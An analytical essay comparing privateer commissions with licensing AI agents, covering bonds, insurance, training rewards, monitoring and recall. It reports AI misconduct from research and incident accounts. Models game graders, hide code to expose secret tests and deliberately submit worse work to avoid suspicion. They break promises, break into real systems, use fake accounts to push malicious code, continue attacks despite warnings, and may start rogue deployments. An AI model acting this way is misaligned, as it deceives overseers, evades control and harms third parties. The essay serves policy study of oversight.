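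In July 1670 Modyford asked for a £1,000 bond from each captain who still lacked a commission. If a captain saw a one-in-five chance of losing it, the bond would have deterred him from breaches worth less than £200. Suppose all 36 captains in Morgan's fleet had posted the same bond, for a total of £36,000. By Morgan's own figure, the Panama plunder was worth £25,000 after the tenth and the fifteenth were deducted. The bonds would have outweighed that sum only if the captains had seen about a 70 per cent chance of losing them. A higher estimate puts the plunder at £70,000, or about £58,000 after the same deductions, which would have outweighed the bonds even if the captains had been certain to lose them.

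The real odds were much lower, since Modyford let the captains who had sacked Granada join Morgan, and Carlisle let captains land their stolen indigo even though they had given security. Even a large bond does little to restrain a captain if the governor who holds it would rather have his help. Future commissions from Jamaica were also worth little to the captains, who could get French ones at Tortuga.

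### What a share of the profit adds

A share of the profit reduces g, the difference between what a breach pays and what lawful work pays. If a company can earn $50,000 by returning stolen cryptocurrency to its owners, or $300,000 by keeping it, g is $250,000, and a bond that deters only gains below $200,000 will not prevent the breach. Raising the lawful reward to $150,000 lowers g to $150,000, and the same bond is then enough.

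Under "no purchase, no pay", a crew that found no lawful prize earned nothing, so it had more reason to take an unlawful one, whose whole value would count as gain. A percentage also pays the same for the wrong target as for the right one. A company on 15 per cent earns $150,000 from seizing $1 million, whether the money belonged to a gang or an honest trader, unless a court can make it return the trader's money.

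### How a penalty on a company reaches the model

Most companies that run AI agents are not looking for plunder. The joinery firm did not want its purchasing agent to log in to a warehouse with someone else's password. A company's gain from this sort of breach is usually the money it saved by not supervising the agent closely enough, so the bond has to outweigh that saving.

If the licensor takes the bond after such a breach, the model itself loses nothing. The bond can affect the model only through the company's managers, who must first decide that preventing another breach is cheaper than paying again. The company can then block some of the agent's tools, rewrite its instructions, pay people to check its work, or ask the developer to retrain the model. The bond has restrained the agent only if one of these measures changes what it does the next time it finds a password.

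Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that rewriting an agent's incentives is hard because a principal must either understand what "motivates" the agent or assume that it responds to the same incentives as a person. Blocking a tool avoids this problem because the block works whatever the agent is pursuing. Written instructions are less dependable because merely rewording them can change a model's behaviour.

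The pressure may also fall on a company that cannot fix the fault. A deployer can usually change an agent's permissions, but only the developer can retrain a model that it keeps on its own servers. Gabison and Xian point out that developers have a reason to resist liability, since they cannot foresee every use of their agents and so cannot quantify the risk. A contract could divide the losses between deployer and developer, but a joinery firm would have little bargaining power against a large AI developer.

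Some deployers are also too poor for the penalty to matter. A company with $300,000 in assets loses no more from a $5 million judgment than from a $300,000 one.

Even a careful, solvent company may supervise its agent too little if the agent can cause more damage than the bond covers. Suppose a company could lose at most $5 million, counting its bond and all its assets, and its agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $50 million of damage. Closer supervision would cost $300,000 a year and halve that chance. This would be worth the money, because it would prevent an average of $500,000 of damage to other people each year. But the company itself would save only about $50,000 a year, so it would not pay for the supervision if it counted only its own money. Raising the bond to $50 million would make the supervision worthwhile for the company, but would also exclude nearly every applicant.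 For work this dangerous, the licensor would do better to require the supervision as a condition of the licence, or to refuse the licence.

### Insurance

Insurance weakens the deterrent because the company no longer bears the whole loss. Suppose the company insures its $1 million bond and agrees to pay the first $100,000 of any loss. If a breach has a one-in-five chance of forfeiting the bond, the average cost of a breach to the company falls from $200,000 to $20,000, plus whatever the insurer adds to its next premium.

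The insurer is now liable for the other $180,000, so it has its own reason to inspect the agent. It could read the logs, insist on spending limits, or charge more for an agent that can read old emails. This may restrain the agent better than the bond did, if the insurer understands AI agents better than the joinery firm does. But if the insurer charges everyone the same price, careful companies pay for careless ones and nobody has much reason to improve.

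A surety, like the two that American privateer owners needed in 1812, normally claims back from the company whatever it has paid the victim. The company that caused the loss therefore bears it, provided the company survives. If the company fails, the surety bears the loss, so it has good reason to find out whom it is backing.

How much a stranger would receive depends on the policy's limits and exclusions. A policy with a $1 million limit leaves $3 million of a $4 million loss unpaid. Liability policies also commonly exclude harm the policyholder intended. The joinery firm did not intend anyone to break in to the warehouse's booking system, but the agent's log might record a plan to do so. Unless the policy specifies whose plans count as intent, a dispute over this exclusion could delay the fishmonger's payment for a long time.

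Insurers also prefer losses that happen independently, and copies of one model can all fail together. If the same fault costs 2,000 policyholders $50,000 each, the insurer owes $100 million at once. It could limit this risk by capping its total payout for any one model, but then victims would not be fully compensated in the accidents that affect the most people. If the law required insurance, a company that no insurer would cover could not operate, so insurers would be doing part of the licensor's job.

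### Plunder and training rewards

The other way to put pressure on an agent is through its training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of behaviour more likely. The score is often called a reward, but it is very different from a privateer's share, which was money the captain already wanted and could spend after the voyage. The model receives nothing it can keep, and forfeiting a bond after the model's release can change its behaviour only if somebody trains it again.

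Like a prize auction, a grader can reward only what it can measure, such as the number of tests a program passes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into a program or playing down problems with their work. A model could have learned these tricks as isolated habits, or it could have learned a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it.

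### The experiments on o3

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure this general tendency, which they call reward-seeking. A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the users want, so the team had to make the users' wants and the grader's rewards conflict.

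They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a single training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader preferred one style of computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The measure was the difference between the two copies:

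gap = (rate of style f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of style f when the grader prefers the opposite)

A large positive gap means the model's behaviour follows the grader rather than the leadership. The researchers put these claims into training documents because a model that reads them in its instructions may detect that it is being tested. They needed the second party because a model told only about the grader might reasonably infer that users wanted the same thing.

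Across 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader more than the early ones did. Their preferences among users, leadership and an invented European law changed much less. The increase in following the grader was clear on short programming problems but mixed on a set of longer agentic tasks, which are closer to a licensed agent's work.

The team then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool, although it could not finish its task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often each version broke the promise:

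| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any of the documents. The larger change was therefore the fall to 9 per cent after it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced similar results.

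This means that expected rewards can restrain a model very strongly, which a licensor could find encouraging. But the late version mostly followed the grader even when the company's leadership wanted the opposite, and a bond changes what the leadership wants. If a company loses its bond and announces a stricter policy, but the grader keeps rewarding finished tasks, a model like this one might carry on as before. The company would also have to change the scoring, or get the model's developer to change it.

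The method passed most of its checks. The researchers trained three models to please a known party and tested whether the gap would identify that party. It did on most tests, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat at coding tasks. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 percentage points on one coding style, against 33 for the original. Kimi K2.5's gap rose only from 2 to 15.

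### Does training usually have this effect?

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this stage of training. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo may simply have had less of the relevant training, or a different kind. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that every model trained by reward comes to follow its grader.

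*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the model's output stated that it was in an evaluation. This does not contradict vigji's result, because a model can detect a test without changing its behaviour to please the grader. But a model has to detect a test before it can behave well only for the test.

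Variety in training may help explain why some models become reward-seekers and others don't. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of why traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward.

Suppose a developer spreads 10,000 practice attempts evenly over ten tasks. A trick that works on only one task gets up to 1,000 chances to earn reward. With 1,000 tasks, it gets up to ten. The habit of working out what the grader rewards could earn reward in all 10,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which reward-seeking prevails if there is enough variety, even when it starts out very rare. If this is right, the general-purpose agents that companies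 most want to buy are also the most likely to follow a grader. This is still a prediction about training, and Olmo shows that real models may not behave as predicted.

### From the laboratory to licensed agents

None of these experiments tested a bond, and they provide only limited evidence about the agents that companies now use. The o3 versions had no safety training, the researchers had planted the beliefs they were testing, and all the tasks involved code or a simulated workplace. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested.

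Some of the cited evidence comes from newer models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Its rate of detected cheating was the highest METR had recorded for any public model on that test setup. Anthropic found that a Claude Mythos model had obtained a task's answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

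The Mythos case is especially awkward for a licensor because an agent that disguises a breach lowers q. The company might then save money on supervision, keep its bond and believe that nothing had gone wrong. Logs would reveal some of this, but they may not record the agent's reasons. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training, it found signs in about 5 per cent of the sampled attempts that the model was taking a grader into account, although neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

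Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in everyday use as a kind of grader, so the outside accountant who reviews the joinery firm's purchases could be one too. An agent that aimed to satisfy him might buy honestly when it expected him to read the log and behave differently when it did not. Privateers were hard to control out of sight for a similar reason, although a captain at least knew he might have to face the court when he came home.

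### Evidence that would settle the question

A licensor could test bonds by randomly assigning similar companies to post bonds of different sizes and having outside reviewers count the breaches. It should also record what each company changed, since a company might respond to a large bond by supervising its agents better or by hiding its mistakes. If breaches fell only where companies had added software limits or human checks, the bond would be changing how companies manage their agents while leaving the model itself largely unchanged.

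Researchers could test whether the model had changed by running the same agents without those limits in a safe copy of the workplace. In some runs, it would look as if a reviewer would read the log, and in others as if nobody would. If the agents from companies with large bonds behaved better in both, the penalty had probably led to better training. If they behaved better only when a reviewer seemed to be reading, the licensor would need to keep inspecting.

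Telling the agent about the bond would be a poor substitute for these tests. The agent might behave well because it recognised the experiment, as GPT-5.5 did when researchers stated the grader's preference. The invented-document method could help here too. Researchers could teach copies of a released model opposite things about what a licensor's reviewer rewards, then compare how they behaved.

A trial of bonds could measure their effect only on fairly common breaches. If a disastrous breach happens once in every 10,000 company-years of licensed work, a two-year trial with 500 companies would cover 1,000 company-years. There would be about a 90 per cent chance that no disaster occurred during the trial, with or without a bond.

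## Whether a licence can be withdrawn once AI agents are at work

A licence that does little to restrain an AI agent may still be useful if the licensor can withdraw it. The essay *Letters of Marque for AI Agents* assumes the licensor can, but Neal thinks governments give up control when they issue letters of marque.

Withdrawing a licence stops a breach only if the licensor notices the breach, the order to stop arrives in time, the agent obeys it, and neither the agent nor its user can carry on without the licence. Because all four conditions must hold, their probabilities multiply. Suppose a licensor notices 80 per cent of breaches, its order arrives in time in half of those cases, the agent obeys 95 per cent of timely orders, and 90 per cent of users then have no way to continue. Withdrawal would stop only about 34 per cent of breaches. Perfect obedience would raise this to 36 per cent,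 while delivering 90 per cent of orders in time would raise it to 62 per cent.

### Which conditions failed in the Caribbean

Governors usually noticed breaches, because the victims complained and the captains came home to sell what they had taken. Orders travelled slowly by ship, but even Morgan's recall reached him in time. It failed because Modyford let him sail again on terms Morgan had set. Captains obeyed poorly throughout the period. The French sent Vanhorn to catch a pirate, for example, and he sacked Vera Cruz instead. After 1671, control most often failed because crews could get French commissions at Tortuga and carry on without an English licence.

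### Noticing a breach

AI agents leave much better records than privateers did. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, reports that agents involved in recent break-ins left a great deal of evidence in their logs and written reasoning. Current systems seem fairly bad at hiding their misbehaviour from human reviewers. Rein does not expect this to last and wants companies to guard the software that records and displays an agent's activity as carefully as any other security system.

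Somebody also has to read the records. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, about seven months after it happened in January.

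The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. No governor could have checked nearly as much, but one version of Claude was checking others, and Kolt warns that an AI monitor may share the faults of the agent it watches. Anthropic had overlooked other problems too. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse.

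METR has judged Anthropic's monitoring from outside. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by acting against their developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

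This is a problem for a licensor, because models' limited ability protects people less with each new model, and monitoring would have to replace it. METR's review was fairly lightweight, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report and may have missed checks that the report described poorly. The review was also about catastrophes, while a licensor would more often look for small breaches, such as an agent falsely claiming that a joinery firm is a charity. These are easier to miss.

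An outside reviewer also depends on what the developer is willing to disclose. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review of the risk report, and did neither. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers.

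In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access that employees have. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. If Gyges is right about the authority, Anthropic is like a privateer captain who can dismiss the inspector of his own ship. A state could remove that power by making evaluators' access a condition of the developer's licence.

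### How far an agent gets before the order arrives

Charles II's ministers sent their orders by slow ships, but the raids they wanted to stop were slow too. Arlington's order took two months to reach Jamaica, and Morgan then took another five to reach Panama. An order to stop an AI agent arrives almost instantly, but the agent can finish the damage before anyone decides to send that order.

In a case at OpenAI that Rein cites, most of the delay in stopping an agent came after a person had begun reviewing its behaviour. The company's monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and the review began three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. At one action every ten seconds, an agent could take up to 108 actions before the review began and another 900 before the run ended. OpenAI may have had a good reason to let the run continue, perhaps to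 learn what the agent was doing, but a licensor whose agent was harming a stranger would need to stop it sooner.

Faster reviewers would help, but for some actions any recall comes too late. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes reversible threats from irreversible ones, and monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action. A licensor could use the same distinctions. If the joinery firm's agent buys the wrong hinges, a review the next day is good enough. If it tries to email a client's drawings to a stranger, the software has to block the message or hold it until a person approves. The report also expresses less confidence about agents outside the company, rating catastrophic harm from customers' use as less likely than harm from use inside Anthropic, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

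Short licences are another way to save time, because they stop the agent unless they are renewed. Suppose the purchasing agent needs a new delegation token every ten minutes, and the issuing software refuses one while a spending alarm is open. The agent loses access to its suppliers within ten minutes, even if everyone at the firm has gone home. Governors who granted commissions for only a few months had the same idea, but their captains could alter the dates. However, with short licences a false alarm also stops a well-behaved agent, possibly halfway through an urgent order.

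### Whether the agent obeys

An agent's obedience matters most when the instruction to stop is a message that the agent has to read and act on. The agent that deleted a researcher's email early in 2026 ignored such messages. A developer or deployer can instead shut down the program, which works whatever the agent is trying to do. Jamaica did much the same when it took Captain Searles's rudder and sails. But a shutdown does not cancel an order that the agent has already placed with a supplier.

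The clearest case of agents exceeding their instructions in 2026 came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access, and they ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. In the worst run, AISI (2026) reports, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

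Incidents like this happened in several runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), which summarises AISI's first report, counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. If the 43 runs are among the 122, the other models took such actions in only one of 79 runs, so a licensor could avoid many of them by choosing carefully which models to license.

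The conditions were unusual, and AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. It is less clear that the models in the four earlier break-ins were disobeying anyone, because they had good reason to treat their targets as imaginary. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had connected them to the internet by mistake.

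Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames not only the security failures but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Morgan's captains reasoned in much the same way when they chose Panama.

Going beyond a task is different from defying an order to stop, which follow-up tests on Mythos 5 came closer to examining. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that the model continued even when it was warned during the tests about the risk to real people, and Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) describes resistance to stopping the attack. However, a model that ignores a warning might still obey an order.

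Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. If it was mainly awareness, a licensor could learn little from good results in such tests about how the same agents behave at work.

### Carrying on without the licence

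When an agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer can stop it by closing the user's account. The user keeps the instructions, the files and the list of suppliers, but loses the model. He can then switch to another developer, much as English crews turned to the French. Developers could make this harder by sharing the names of banned users.

A developer has no such control once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers. The developer cannot switch off those copies and probably does not know how many there are.

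Attackers already use models in ways that a licensor would struggle to stop. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It explained that attackers combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell access to an API, the connection through which a customer's program uses a developer's model. The hacking software was meant for organisations testing their own defences. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

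Resold access is easier to cut off than an open model, because the resold model still runs on the developer's servers. Once the developer identifies the account the reseller is using, it can close that account. The nearest Caribbean equivalent is a French commission that one captain passed to another. Someone using a downloaded model is more like the pirate Hamlin, who had no commission to withdraw.

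The comparison with crews who changed flags fails because those crews had one ship at a time and could not do without a friendly harbour. A user can copy a downloaded model onto many machines and needs no port, but still needs other people's cooperation for some kinds of work. A purchasing agent is useless if suppliers and banks turn away unlicensed agents. Withdrawing a licence is needed more against agents that break into computers, but it hardly affects them because they don't depend on their targets' cooperation.

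The crews also decided for themselves to leave Jamaica, whereas an AI agent's work usually moves to another model because the user chooses one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined, among other things, whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could carry on by themselves. According to URIBurner's summary of that report, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, meaning agents running without the company's permission, but could not have made them very robust. That result was reassuring in March, but developers have since released more capable models.

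Developers can also point to open models and argue, as Modyford did, that strict terms only drive people elsewhere. The NCSC's warning shows this danger is real, but a developer that wants to keep a profitable customer has a reason to exaggerate it.

Even when nobody can withdraw a model, defenders can still protect the computers it attacks. The NCSC found that the attacks used no new weaknesses and were easy to detect, and that ordinary good security could have prevented nearly all of them. It warned that future tools might be harder to detect.

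### Whether a licensor that earns from its agents will revoke

An order to stop only works if the licensor is willing to send it. Developers may be reluctant because they earn money when customers run agents on their models. Anthropic also filed in October 2026 to sell its shares to the public, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* (2026), and investors will presumably notice if it withdraws a popular product.

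This pressure grows with the amount the developer has to withdraw. If it has 20,000 customers who all pay the same, banning one costs it 0.005 per cent of its revenue. If the fault is in a model they all use, a recall could stop nearly all of its revenue until it had a replacement. A developer is therefore likely to ban a customer much more readily than it recalls a model, even though a fault in the model could do far more damage.

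Anthropic's record gives some support to both sides. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin pointed out that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were costly but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of them.

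Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies comes closest to suspending a paying service, but it was based on where the companies were located, regardless of what their agents had done. Delaying Mythos was a refusal to issue a licence, which is easier than revoking one because customers do not yet depend on it. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training after the recent incidents. This may delay their next models, but it does not show that either company would withdraw one that customers were already using.

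Calvin also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later backed away from this explanation. A licensor that makes money from its agents has a reason to prefer such explanations, because it can fix a setup mistake without recalling the model.

A regulator that took no fees from agents would be freer to revoke licences. It could still hesitate if the government came to rely on the companies it licensed, which could easily happen in the American hacking programme.

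### How to test a recall

Licensors could learn a lot from unannounced drills. They could stage a harmless breach in a copy of a company's systems, time how long its staff took to notice, and count the agent's actions before the order to stop arrived. They could first send the order as a message, to see whether the agent obeyed, and then shut down the program.

If an agent obeyed in all 100 drills, the licensor could be 95 per cent confident that it would ignore fewer than about three orders in 100. That might be good enough for a purchasing agent. But if a regulator recalled 10,000 copies at once, up to 300 could keep running until someone shut them down. This calculation holds only if the agent behaves the same way in a drill as at work. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training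 has simply taught them to do well on the tests.

Drills would be less useful for studying users who carry on without a licence. To learn about them, investigators could record whether each attacker had used an open model, resold access or an ordinary account. Developers could stop many attacks by policing their accounts better if most attackers had used resold access, but withdrawing licences would make little difference to attackers if most had used open models.

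Developers could also publish how long they took to cut off each customer after learning of a serious breach, and roughly how much the customer was paying. If the customers who paid the most kept their access longest after similar breaches, the fees would be the most likely reason.
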